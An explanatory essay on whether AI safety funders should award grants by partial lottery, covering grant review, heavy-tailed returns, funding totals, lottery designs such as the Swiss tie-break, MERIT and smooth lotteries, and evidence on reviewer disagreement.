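# Partial lotteries for AI safety grants and the argument from heavy-tailed returns

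## Grant rounds, partial lotteries and heavy-tailed returns

A partial lottery is a way of awarding research grants in which reviewers screen the proposals and chance decides among some or all of those that pass. A few public and private funders of science have run such lotteries since 2013, mostly in programmes for early or risky research. AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, depends heavily on grants, and its funders now have far more money to award than they had even two years ago. Whether they should use lotteries too is disputed, and both sides can start from the belief that a few projects produce most of the good. Supporters can argue that ranking proposals seems wasteful if nobody can tell beforehand which projects those will be, while opponents can argue that such important projects seem worth a great deal of work to find.

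### How a grant round runs

Most research funders work in rounds. The funder publishes a call, which describes the research it wants, the money available and the deadline. Researchers apply, usually with a written plan, a budget and an account of their past work. The funder first screens out ineligible, weak or harmful proposals, which takes less work than expert review. In expert review, specialists read and score each remaining proposal, and a panel meets to debate the scores. Funders differ in what they ask the panel to weigh. The Australian Research Council, for example, gives 70% of the weight to the proposal and 30% to the researchers. The panel uses the scores to rank the proposals, and the funder pays for them from the top down until the money runs out. The rank or score at which that happens is called the funding line.

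Suppose 200 eligible proposals arrive, screening removes 120 as too weak, and the budget covers 20. Expert reviewers must then find the best 20 of the remaining 80. Most advocates of lotteries accept the screening but dispute this second step.

That second cut takes a lot of time from both applicants and reviewers. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, cite a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. A panel at a large agency may receive hundreds of applications in one call and spend four or five full days discussing them, on top of the time its members spend writing reviews. The US National Institutes of Health usually funds between the top 10% and the top 20% of applications, so most applicants get no grant for their work.

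Applying for AI safety funding can take much less work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe, offers around $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application should take under an hour for anyone who already has a project in mind. Astralis expects to reply within four weeks and decide within eight. It also assesses applications as they come in, which makes a lottery harder to run because there is no pool to draw from. A funder that works this way would have to hold applications until a batch had formed, or give each one a separate random chance.

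### Full and partial lotteries

A full lottery draws among all eligible proposals without judging their merit. In the example above, each of the 200 applicants would have one chance in ten. A partial lottery screens proposals for merit first. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, describe the practice as funding a random subset of the eligible applicants whom review panels have rated positively. The proposals judged good enough to fund make up the fundable pool, here 80, and each of them has one chance in four. Some designs fund outstanding proposals without a draw.

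Full lotteries have been proposed but almost never used. Gigerenzer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to partial lotteries, think a draw is reasonable only after some evaluation.

Histories of the idea usually start with the science journalist Daniel Greenberg. In *Chance and grants*, a one-page piece in *The Lancet* of 28 February, Greenberg (1998) argued that luck already decided much of the competition for grants and that a lottery would do the job as well for less money. Three weeks earlier, in *Peer review*, the physicist Les Allen (1998) had urged a British research council to abolish its panels and referees and allocate all its funds by lottery. Allen had a grievance, having lost six of eight applications between 1971 and 1982, but he also drew on an argument from the physicist Rudolf Peierls that nobody can know which research will turn out to matter, so a funder should support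 as many projects as it can. This is a good reason to spread money widely but a weaker one to draw lots, since a funder can also support more projects by making smaller grants and choosing each by judgement.

The sociologist Ann Oakley replied to Allen within a week in *Let's have a grant lottery* (Oakley, 1998). She recalled a suggestion made some years before to the grants board of another British council. After an initial screening, the board would randomly assign proposals to either peer review or a lottery, and later compare the outcomes of the two groups of projects. The board responded with "a stunned silence". Oakley's plan was more useful than Allen's because it would have directly measured what peer review adds after screening.

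Fifteen years later, in 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major agency to fund by partial lottery, in a scheme for early-stage, potentially transformative health research. The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, followed in 2017. According to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, the foundation's panel first filters out the weaker proposals, then picks the strongest for half of the money, and a draw among the remaining proposals decides who gets the other half. By early 2025, about a dozen funders worldwide had used some form of partial lottery.

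### Heavy tails, and what anyone could have foreseen

Returns are heavy-tailed when a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. Probability theory has a stricter definition, for distributions whose extreme values thin out more slowly than an exponential curve, but the argument about grants rarely depends on it. If 99 of 100 funded projects produce one unit of value each and the last produces 99, that one project accounts for half of the total of 198. The average is 1.98, almost double what a typical project achieves. Anyone who examined five of the projects at random would have a 95% chance of missing the big one and concluding that the programme was mediocre.

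Science seems lopsided in roughly this way. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe publications, patents and impact as highly skewed across scientists, with a few people far above the rest.

The 99 is a realised value, meaning how the project turned out, so a funder can't know it when making the decision. A funder can act only on foreseen value, which is what a well-informed reviewer could have expected beforehand. Its natural measure is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The foreseen values of the same 100 projects depend heavily on how much reviewers can tell in advance.

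| What reviewers can tell beforehand | Foreseen value of each project |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.98 for all 100 |
| The big success is one of a certain ten | 10.8 for each of the ten, 1 for each of the other 90 |
| Exactly which project it is | 99 for one, 1 for each of the other 99 |

Every row has the same heavy-tailed outcomes, and only the reviewers' foresight differs. With no foresight, the proposals deserve equal scores, and no amount of review can beat a random draw. With the partial foresight of the middle row, a reviewer still cannot name the winner, but a shortlisted proposal is worth, on average, more than ten times as much as one outside the shortlist. Evidence that a few projects produce most of the value is therefore not evidence that nobody can pick them.

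A grant's realised value sometimes depends on events that no reviewer could have known about. The European Research Council funded curiosity-driven work on mRNA cancer vaccines years before COVID-19 appeared, and researchers quickly adapted it when the pandemic came. Even a perfect panel would have undervalued those proposals at the time.

A case from AI safety is harder to interpret. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger, who runs the field's largest funder, recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to students connected with a Stanford group, whose side project was a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It grew into MATS, a research fellowship that now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni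 work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger writes that many of the most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". But a grantmaker, a person who finds, investigates and decides on grants for a funder, chose this project despite its unpromising start, so its success isn't clear evidence for a lottery. Berger's account is also a funder's success story, and it doesn't include a count of similar side projects that came to nothing.

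A grant's value can also be negative. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, reports that some grantmakers regret grants they came to see as harmful, such as advocacy that caused a political backlash or poor research that discredited a promising approach. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice charity funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.) Because of this risk, funders have to screen applications for potential harm before any draw.

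### What AI safety work is and who pays for it

Much of the technical work starts from the worry that AI systems could be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers never intended. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for research on adversarial attacks, sophisticated misbehaviour in large language models and ways to see what goes on inside a model, among other topics. The field also includes policy research and advocacy, security, measurement of what AI systems can do, and programmes like MATS that train people to work in it.

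In 2017 donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in total. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million. The funder's own published total is lower. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024; the larger figure probably takes in policy work as well. For 2026 the funder is on track to commit over $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of the previous year. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, equals almost half of the 2025 total. (Concentrated spending is not evidence of concentrated returns. It reflects what the funder foresees, and the results will come later.)

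The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled in the middle of the year, gives estimates for the other main funders.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $350M |
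| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with several donors | $0 | $20M |
| Manifund | Open platform for regranting | $6M | $6M |
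| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes fast grants | $0 | $4M |

Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Even so, the 2026 column adds up to nearly $1.8 billion, and there is little doubt about the order of magnitude or about how much of the money one organisation controls.

Small funds matter more than their totals suggest, because they pay for people who are not yet well known. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Manifund uses regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to individuals who each choose grants independently, and it can make a grant within days. AI companies also contribute, sometimes in kind. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits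 for the company's model-training service. Governments mostly provide funding through their own AI safety institutes, though the British institute also makes grants to outside researchers.

Berger told Smith (2026), in the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to roughly $40 billion a year of new giving across all causes, if donors spend a tenth of their new assets annually. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the value of AI companies crashed, since many of the donors hold their wealth in those companies.

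A lottery could allocate only part of this money. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, and a lottery can't select an organisation that a grantmaker still has to persuade someone to found. Lotteries suit open calls better. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both run rounds with fixed dates, and a single call in this field might attract 500 projects.

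Grant size also affects the relative cost of review. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025 for $157 million, an average of under $800,000. Manifund's 234 grants averaged about $26,000. A day of expert review costs about the same in either case, but that cost is up to thirty times as large a share of the average Manifund grant.

### The question in exact form

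Delay is the easiest drawback to overlook. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and needed seed money for a new organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower decision would probably have lost both researchers.

Let *R* stand for the expected value of the projects that full review would choose from the fundable pool, *D* for the expected value of a random draw from the same pool with the same budget, and *C* for everything the extra review costs, expressed in the same units. Further review is worth having when

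*R* − *D* > *C*.

Three common claims bear on different parts of this inequality. Very unequal outcomes increase what *R* − *D* would be if reviewers had perfect foresight. How well reviewers actually predict outcomes determines how much of that gain they capture. The expense of review is *C*, which can be too high even when reviewers predict well, or low enough to justify review even when they do only slightly better than chance. A funder deciding whether to draw lots therefore has to ask whether further review after screening would add enough value to justify the money, staff time and delay.

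## How a partial lottery is run

How much review a lottery saves depends on when the draw takes place. Funders have mostly used three designs, which differ in how finely reviewers must sort the proposals before the draw. In a fourth design, lottery-first, the draw comes before review. The table applies all four to the earlier example of 200 applications, 80 fundable proposals and 20 grants.

| Design | What reviewers decide | Where chance enters | Review removed |
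|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-break at the funding line | A full ranking of the 80 | Among, say, four tied proposals for the last two grants | The last debate over the tied proposals |
| Pool with bypass | Which 10 of the 80 are best | Among the other 70, for 10 grants | All ranking below the top 10 |
| Fundable pool | Whether each proposal is good enough | Among all 80, for 20 grants | All ranking |
| Lottery-first | A ranking of, say, 60 applications drawn from the 200 | Among all 200, before review | All review of the other 140 |

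### The four designs in practice

A tie-break lottery changes almost nothing about ordinary review. The panel scores and ranks the proposals, and a draw decides only between those at the funding line that the panel can't separate. Feliciani and colleagues list the Swiss National Science Foundation, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council and funders in Norway and Ireland as users of this design. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues describe the 2019 Swiss pilot, which covered fellowships for postdoctoral researchers, in *Research funder's handbook*. Two panel members scored each proposal, and those scores usually decided the outcome for the top and bottom groups. The full panel discussed and ranked only the middle group. Only 12 proposals, about 4% of the total, reached the draw. Most of the saving in effort probably came from the early sorting, which a funder can adopt without a lottery.

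In a pool with bypass, the panel funds its favourites directly and a lottery decides among the other fundable proposals. The Austrian Science Fund received 401 applications in its first such round, which was for bold early-stage research. Staff removed 95 on formal grounds, and members of the fund's board cut the remaining 306 to 122. An international jury judged 43 of these worth funding and chose 12 of them directly. In the last step, the board awarded another 12 grants, half of the total, by drawing lots among the remaining 31 proposals, which gave each a 39% chance.

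The Volkswagen Foundation drew from the whole fundable pool, including the proposals that the jury had just picked. If one of those was drawn, the foundation did not draw a replacement. This gave it a random sample of the pool to compare with the jury's choices. Both funders also gave jurors a wild card to back a proposal that the others would not support. Unusual ideas could therefore get past the majority without a draw, but the German jurors seldom used their wild cards, and the Austrian jurors used none in the first two rounds.

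New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a fundable pool with no bypass. Three reviewers read each anonymous proposal, which can be at most six pages long. The proposal enters the pool if all three judge that it could transform its field and at least two judge that it is viable. Reviewers don't score or rank proposals, so they avoid the work of comparing them, but they still have to read every one.

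Only the lottery-first design reduces the number of applications reviewers have to read. Feliciani and colleagues mention a version proposed by Luebber and colleagues in 2023. A full lottery picks the applications that go on to an ordinary panel. A German programme has since drawn lots before peer review. If applicants write a full proposal only after winning the draw, the design saves them time too. But in the example above, the best application would have a 70% chance of going unread. This is a serious drawback if reviewers would have recognised that application's quality and if one project may be worth as much as all the others together.

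### What simulations show

Feliciani and colleagues used computer simulations to compare ordinary review, a full lottery and the three established designs. Each simulated call had 100 proposals, each with a reference score between 0 and 1 that stood for what the panel would conclude with unlimited time and knowledge. The panel's actual score added random error and a bias, such as a preference for male applicants. The errors were large, with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with about 0.11 for the reference scores. The researchers then measured how closely the awards followed the reference scores, how far they reflected the bias, and how evenly they were spread across proposals over many runs of the same call.

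Tie-break lotteries selected about as well as ordinary review and corrected almost none of the bias, though they spread the awards a little more evenly. Results for the bypass design depended heavily on the share of grants awarded by lottery. The design resembled ordinary review when that share was 10% and a draw from the whole fundable pool when it was 90%, which corrected much more of the bias but followed the reference scores much less closely. Feliciani and colleagues found no literature that explained or tested any funder's choice of this share, even though the share mattered more than whether the funder held a lottery at all.

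In simulations with tougher competition, where the bar was higher and only a quarter of the proposals were funded, a draw from the fundable pool selected clearly better than a full lottery. Even a pass-or-fail judgement was therefore useful. But in all these comparisons, selection was measured by how well it agreed with the panel's own ideal judgement, so the simulations can't show whether the proposals a panel would ideally prefer go on to succeed.

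### The Swiss method for finding ties

A tie-break lottery needs a rule for what counts as a tie. In the 2019 pilot, the Swiss panels looked for a gap in the average scores near the funding line, and they struggled when there was none. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, offer a statistical replacement. Their model splits each score into parts:

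*y*ᵢⱼ = *ȳ* + *θ*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢⱼ + error

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the score that assessor *j* gives to proposal *i*, *ȳ* is the average of all scores, *θ*ᵢ is the proposal's quality relative to that average, and *λ*ᵢⱼ reflects how strict or generous the assessor is. A low score from a strict assessor therefore counts less against a proposal than the same score from a generous one.

The method is Bayesian, which means that it gives probabilities for the unknown qualities instead of single estimates. From these it calculates each proposal's expected rank:

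ER(*i*) = 1 + Σ Pr(*θ*ₕ ≥ *θ*ᵢ), summed over every rival *h*

A proposal's expected rank is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is at least as good. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true rank with a stated probability. Suppose five proposals compete for two grants.

| Proposal | Average score (1 to 6) | Expected rank | 50% credible interval for the rank | Result |
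|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 1.24 | 1 to 1 | Funded |
| B | 4.5 | 2.80 | 2 to 4 | Enters the draw |
| C | 4.6 | 2.99 | 2 to 4 | Enters the draw |
| D | 4.4 | 3.20 | 2 to 4 | Enters the draw |
| E | 3.1 | 4.77 | 5 to 5 | Rejected |

Under the model, A has a 90% chance of being better than B, C a 45% chance, D a 40% chance and E a 5% chance. These add up to 1.8, and adding 1 gives B's expected rank of 2.8. B ranks ahead of C despite a lower average score because, in this example, two generous assessors had to abstain from voting on B.

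The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget covers, which here is B's 2.80. A's interval lies entirely on the better side of the line and E's entirely on the worse side. The intervals of B, C and D all contain the line, so a lottery among those three decides the remaining grant. Under ordinary funding by average score, C would have received it.

Heyard and colleagues call the choice of a 50% interval political. The Swiss agency chose it to keep the draws small, since a 95% interval would usually treat many more proposals as tied. When Heyard and colleagues applied the method to the fellowship round of February 2020, only two of the five panels needed a draw. The medicine panel had 14 proposals under discussion and money for seven. Five were funded outright, four went into a draw for the last two grants, and the rest were rejected.

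The method is only modestly more accurate than simple averages. In a simulation with 50 proposals and ten assessors, the typical error in a proposal's rank fell from about 2.1 places to 1.9. The method also needs a lot of scores. The Swiss fellowship panels had between 14 and 29 members, and a small fund with two or three reviewers per application would probably get much wider intervals and more applications in the draw.

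### When a draw passes over the better proposal

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, argue that funders who trust the Swiss model have no need to draw lots. A lottery's expected value is an average over the sets of proposals it might select, so it can't exceed the value of the best set. In the table, a funder that wanted the best expected ranks would fund A and B. The proof takes the review scores as given, though, so it isn't an argument against a lottery that saves the work of producing them.

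They also object to any uniform draw among all the proposals above a threshold, which is how a fundable pool works. If every reviewer gave proposal P a 5 or a 6 and proposal Q a 3 or a 4, and both passed, the draw could fund Q and reject P, although the funder's own evidence clearly favours P. Goldberg and colleagues want to rule this out with a condition called ex post validity, which requires any outcome that funds Q to fund P as well if the lowest plausible quality of P is above the highest plausible quality of Q.

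The Swiss method meets this condition. Every interval in its draw contains the funding line, so no interval can lie entirely above another. New Zealand's council has no scores for comparing fundable proposals, but only because it chose not to collect any. The objection is strongest against funders that score proposals in detail and then ignore the scores in the draw.

The alternative that Goldberg and colleagues offer is a selection rule named MERIT. It starts from an interval for each proposal, which can be as simple as the lowest and highest score that reviewers gave. If two intervals overlap, the funder cannot say which proposal is better. Any ranking that respects the clear comparisons could then be the true one. With *k* grants to award, MERIT sets each proposal's probability of winning, *p*ᵢ, so as to do as well as possible under the least favourable of those rankings:

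maximise over *p* the minimum over *σ* of Σ *p*ᵢ · [*σ*(*i*) ≤ *k*], with Σ *p*ᵢ = *k*

Here *σ* is a possible ranking, and the bracket equals one if that ranking puts proposal *i* in the top *k* and zero otherwise. If *σ* is the true ranking, the sum is therefore the expected number of top proposals that get funded. When three indistinguishable proposals compete for one grant, any fixed choice could score zero, but equal odds guarantee a score of one-third. Finally, to enforce ex post validity, the computer moves probability from Q to P wherever P clearly beats Q, until P is certain to be funded or Q is certain not to be. The funder then draws lots with the resulting odds.

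The two rules gave almost the same results on Swiss grant data. MERIT funded 28.3% of the proposals outright and entered 3.4% in the draw, compared with 28.0% and 3.7% under the Swiss rule. The rules differed more on papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. With one way of forming the intervals, papers in MERIT's draw had chances of selection ranging from 16% to 83%, while every paper in the Swiss rule's draw had a 20% chance.

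MERIT's target is less suitable if returns are heavy-tailed. The target is the number of top *k* proposals that win, so missing the best of 20 counts the same as missing the twentieth. MERIT also optimizes for the worst case, while a funder that wants the most impact on average would care about expected value.

Both rules can also lower a proposal's chance of funding when the budget grows. Suppose that W is clearly better than Y and Z, but X can't be ranked against any of the three. With one grant, only W or X can be the best, so each gets a one-half chance. With two grants, W is certain to be in the top two and is funded outright. X, Y and Z each get a one-third chance at the other grant, so X's chance falls from one-half to one-third. When Goldberg and colleagues ran the Swiss rule on real scores, some proposals' chances fell from 75% to 52% as the number of grants rose from 89 to 90.

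### Smoother odds

Sharp boundaries between groups also let small scoring changes cause large jumps in a proposal's odds. If one reviewer adds a single point, a proposal can move from no chance of funding into the pool, where it has the same odds as everyone else in the draw. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tested this on Swiss grant data, with money for 10% of the proposals. They found that a one-point change in one review could shift a proposal's odds by as much as 92 percentage points under the Swiss rule and 47 under MERIT. For this test, they formed the intervals by leaving out one reviewer at a time, not with the Swiss model. Jumps of this size defeat one purpose of a lottery, which is to make small differences in scores matter less.

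They call a lottery smooth if the total change in all the proposals' odds is never more than a fixed multiple, *L*, of the total change in the scores. Their Clipped Linear Lottery has this property. The funder rescales the review scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them for each proposal to get *u*ᵢ. It then sets the odds with one formula:

*p*ᵢ = *w* · *u*ᵢ + *b*, cut off at 0 and 1

The slope *w* determines how fast a proposal's chance of winning rises with its score. The constant *b* is the same for every proposal, and the funder adjusts it until the chances add up to the number of grants. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, four candidates compete for two grants, *w* is 2 and *b* is −0.6. A score of 0.4 then gives a 20% chance and a score of 0.7 gives an 80% chance. Anyone at 0.3 or below is certain to lose, and anyone at 0.8 or above is certain to win. If the candidate at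 0.4 moves up to 0.45, their chance rises to 25% and the chance of the candidate at 0.7 falls to 75%, as long as one of the other two candidates is well below 0.3 and the other is well above 0.8.

With *r* reviews for each proposal, a slope of *Lr*/2 guarantees the chosen smoothness. A smaller *L* flattens the slope and brings more proposals into the draw. Under this rule, a bigger budget never reduces anyone's odds, but some lower-scoring proposals win over higher-scoring ones. If *k* of *n* proposals are funded, their total score is at most *k*(1 − *k*/*n*)/(2*Lr*) lower than that of the top *k* scorers. For 20 grants, 80 proposals, five reviews each and *L* = 1, that is 1.5 points out of a possible 20. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no equally smooth rule can have a much better worst case.

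That figure assumes that value rises at the same rate as the score. If reviewers can recognise the rare outstanding project, value may rise much more steeply near the top of the scale. The limit on the loss rises in proportion to that steepness, so smooth odds could then lead to a large loss.

Smoothness can also conflict with ex post validity. When the intervals are very narrow, validity allows only a strict ranking, and a tiny change in one score can swap the last winner and the first loser. A funder can avoid the conflict by requiring a wider gap before it treats one proposal as clearly better. Otherwise it has to decide which property matters more. MERIT suits a funder that trusts only the order of the scores, while the Clipped Linear Lottery requires some trust in the size of the differences. Goldberg and colleagues have tested both methods on past and simulated reviews, but not in a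 live grant round.

### Practical choices

A larger pool saves more reviewing, but it usually lowers the expected value of a random draw because it lets in weaker proposals. The funder controls the pool's size through the bar for "fundable", the width of the intervals or the slope of the odds. With the Clipped Linear Lottery, the funder can set the largest draw it would accept and then choose the smoothest odds within that limit. The Volkswagen Foundation tied the number of draws to the jury's picks, usually 15 to 20 from a pool of 45 to 85. It reasoned that the pool was probably strong in years when the jury found many excellent proposals.

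Every funding lottery that Feliciani and colleagues found in 2024 gave equal odds to all the proposals in the draw. Some scholars have suggested giving extra tickets to disadvantaged or under-represented applicants. MERIT and the Clipped Linear Lottery use unequal odds to keep information about quality that a uniform draw discards. Unequal odds are harder to explain, and they make the result depend on scores again.

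Funders also have to decide whether proposals that lose the draw may enter again. In the pilots that Bendiscioli and colleagues describe, the Volkswagen Foundation did not allow any rejected proposal to be resubmitted, New Zealand let unsuccessful applicants try again, and Austria accepted resubmissions only from the pool that its jury had judged worth funding. Under Austria's rule, applicants don't have to discard good work because of bad luck. At odds of 39%, a proposal that enters twice has a 62% chance of winning at least once. But returning proposals enlarge the next pool, which lowers everyone's odds, and with one call a year, applicants must wait a year for their second chance.

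The draw itself is cheap. The Volkswagen Foundation used a bingo set that cost about $50, and staff and reviewers took turns at the drum while a legal officer supervised and signed a record. The Swiss agency put numbered slips into opaque capsules, drew them from a transparent bowl and filmed the draw. Austria's board watched a short computer program run live and saved the resulting lists. In New Zealand, two officials separately generate random numbers, one for the list of proposals and one for the list of ranks, and the council then matches the lists. Such precautions can matter legally, as Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court accepted random selection in 2012 on the condition that the procedure was transparent and credible. A draw with unequal odds can be just as easy to audit, because a standard sampling method can produce the whole result from one random number.

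Funders disagree most about what to tell applicants afterwards. The Swiss agency tells both winners and losers when lots decided their case, and writes to losers that their proposal would have won with a larger budget. The Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian fund published their procedures but did not tell winners whether the jury or the draw had chosen them, because they feared that colleagues would look down on winners of the draw. New Zealand tells applicants that their proposal was "funded", "fundable but not funded" or "declined". Applicants in the second group can show that result to another funder as evidence that their proposal passed review and lost only the draw.

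## The case for drawing lots

Supporters of lotteries make three arguments. Panels disagree so much about the same proposals that luck already decides many awards. Competing for grants takes time that researchers could spend on research. And reviewers tend to mark down unusual work, which may be where the rare breakthroughs are. In the inequality *R* − *D* > *C*, disagreement reduces *R* − *D*, the gain from further review, and the time spent increases *C*. Only the bias against unusual work could make *R* − *D* negative, in which case a draw would choose better than reviewers even if review took no time.

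### How much luck already decides

In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied how easily slightly different panels would have changed which proposals Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded. They examined the scores that panel members had given to 2,705 proposals. The council had 45 panels of 7 to 13 members, ranked the proposals by average score and funded 620 of them, or 23%.

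Resampling a panel's scores many times gives each proposal a range of possible ranks without recruiting new reviewers. Each new set is made by drawing at random from the scores the panel gave that proposal, putting each score back before drawing the next, until the set is as large as the original. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018), the philosopher of science Shahar Avin illustrates the method with a panel whose scores of 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 9 average 5.14. One resampled set might be 3, 4, 4, 4, 6, 9 and 9, which averages 5.57.

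| Position across the resampled panels | Funded by the council | Rejected by the council | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always above the funding line | 255 | 0 | 9% |
| Sometimes above it | 365 | 423 | 29% |
| Never above it | 0 | 1,662 | 61% |

59% of the funded grants (365 of 620) would sometimes have missed out on funding. In the least consistent panel, only one proposal always received funding, and another's rank varied from fifth best to last.

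The 59% of funded grants in the middle row each dropped below the line in at least one resampled panel, so a grant that lost very rarely counts the same as one that lost half the time. The figure is therefore not the chance that a funded grant would lose. The rejections were also fairly stable, since 80% of the rejected proposals never won. On the other hand, Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ more than their resampled ones did, because members of a real panel hear the same discussion, usually led by two spokespeople, and so don't score independently.

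Other researchers have given the same proposals to different reviewers. Cole and colleagues (1981) had 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation reviewed again, half of them funded and half not. The decision changed for 25%, whereas tossing a coin would have changed about half. At McGill University's health centre in Montreal, Mayo and colleagues (2006) compared an 11-member committee's verdicts on 32 proposals with those of two reviewers, and found poor agreement. The microbiologists Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, conclude from Mayo's study that using two reviewers leaves a lot to chance and that using scores from the whole committee would leave less. Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the panels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among reviewers of the same application. But all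 25 had eventually won funding, so the experiment did not test whether reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones.

The largest recent study has similar results. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. For a single review this was between 0.18 and 0.29, so most of the variation came from something else. Averaging several reviews helps, at a rate that a standard formula predicts:

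reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one review and *k* is the number of reviews. With *r* at 0.18, five reviews have a combined reliability of 0.52, and 14 are needed to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. The funder with the most reliable reviews would need eight. The four funders used between three and five on average.

Better reviewers might not solve the problem. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who were consistently strict or generous, so correcting for strictness, as the Swiss model does, can remove little of it. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than the average. Discussion doesn't seem to help much either. In a study of medical research proposals in Finland, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) found that panel discussion did not make the scores more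 reliable.

Reliability can also be low because the proposals were alike, even if the reviewers were consistent. At one of the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam, reviewers differed from their shared average by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four. It still had the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores. Some programmes do better. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found high agreement among the experts who assessed applications for European research fellowships and training grants, even before the experts met. Each proposal usually had three experts.

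Funders can also pay for more reliable reviews. Graves and colleagues estimated that moving to 11-member panels would cost about A$18,500 for each additional proposal classified with confidence, or 3% of the value of an average grant. For large grants, that is a strong reason to add reviewers before turning to a lottery.

Random error alone doesn't make a lottery better than a ranking, because a higher-scoring proposal is usually still a slightly better choice. Disagreement among reviewers therefore supports a lottery only if that slight advantage isn't worth the effort of finding it.

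### Sort first, then draw

Reviewers find some judgements easier than others. Graves and colleagues cite a comparison of two review processes for 248 proposals. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.29 for ranking the proposals and 0.44 for only separating the clearly fundable ones from the rest. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a larger contrast. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time among the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time among the best. This is partly because of where the funding threshold lies. Scores differed by more points for poor applications, but two reviewers who call a proposal "fair" and "deficient" both reject it.

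Fang and Casadevall proposed a two-stage lottery for NIH because they think experts can weed out work that is infeasible or badly conceived but can't reliably rank what remains. In the first stage, reviewers would decide which applications were meritorious. In the second, a computer would draw winners from that pool until the money ran out. If the budget covered 10% of applications, the pool would hold the top 20–30%, giving each proposal in it between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of funding.

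Under this proposal, reviewers would write critiques only for the applications they turned down. They would work remotely, since there would be no ranking to argue over, so each application could have more reviewers, including people with the right expertise who can't travel to a panel. Applicants who lost the draw would enter the next one four months later without rewriting anything, though each researcher could have only one application in a draw. New researchers could have a separate lottery with better odds. Staff could still fund someone who repeatedly reached the pool but kept losing the draw.

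The scheme is a fundable-pool lottery without a bypass, so an application that every reviewer considered the best in years would have the same odds as one that barely passed. Fang and Casadevall accept this because they doubt that reviewers can identify the best applications, a claim that depends on how well scores predict results. The evidence on reviewer disagreement supports them less fully, since even in Graves's study 255 proposals won every time, and a funder could fund those directly. Graves and colleagues suggested funding some proposals outright, rejecting others outright and drawing lots among those that are hard to separate.

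NIH itself acknowledges that its scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". It gave this as one reason for a proposal, published in August, to stop reporting precise overall scores and place each application in one of three bands (NIH, 2026). The top 25% would be "most competitive", the next 25% "competitive", and the rest "not discussed". Panels would still calculate the scores, but neither applicants nor the staff who recommend awards would see them. NIH took comments on the plan until 13 October.

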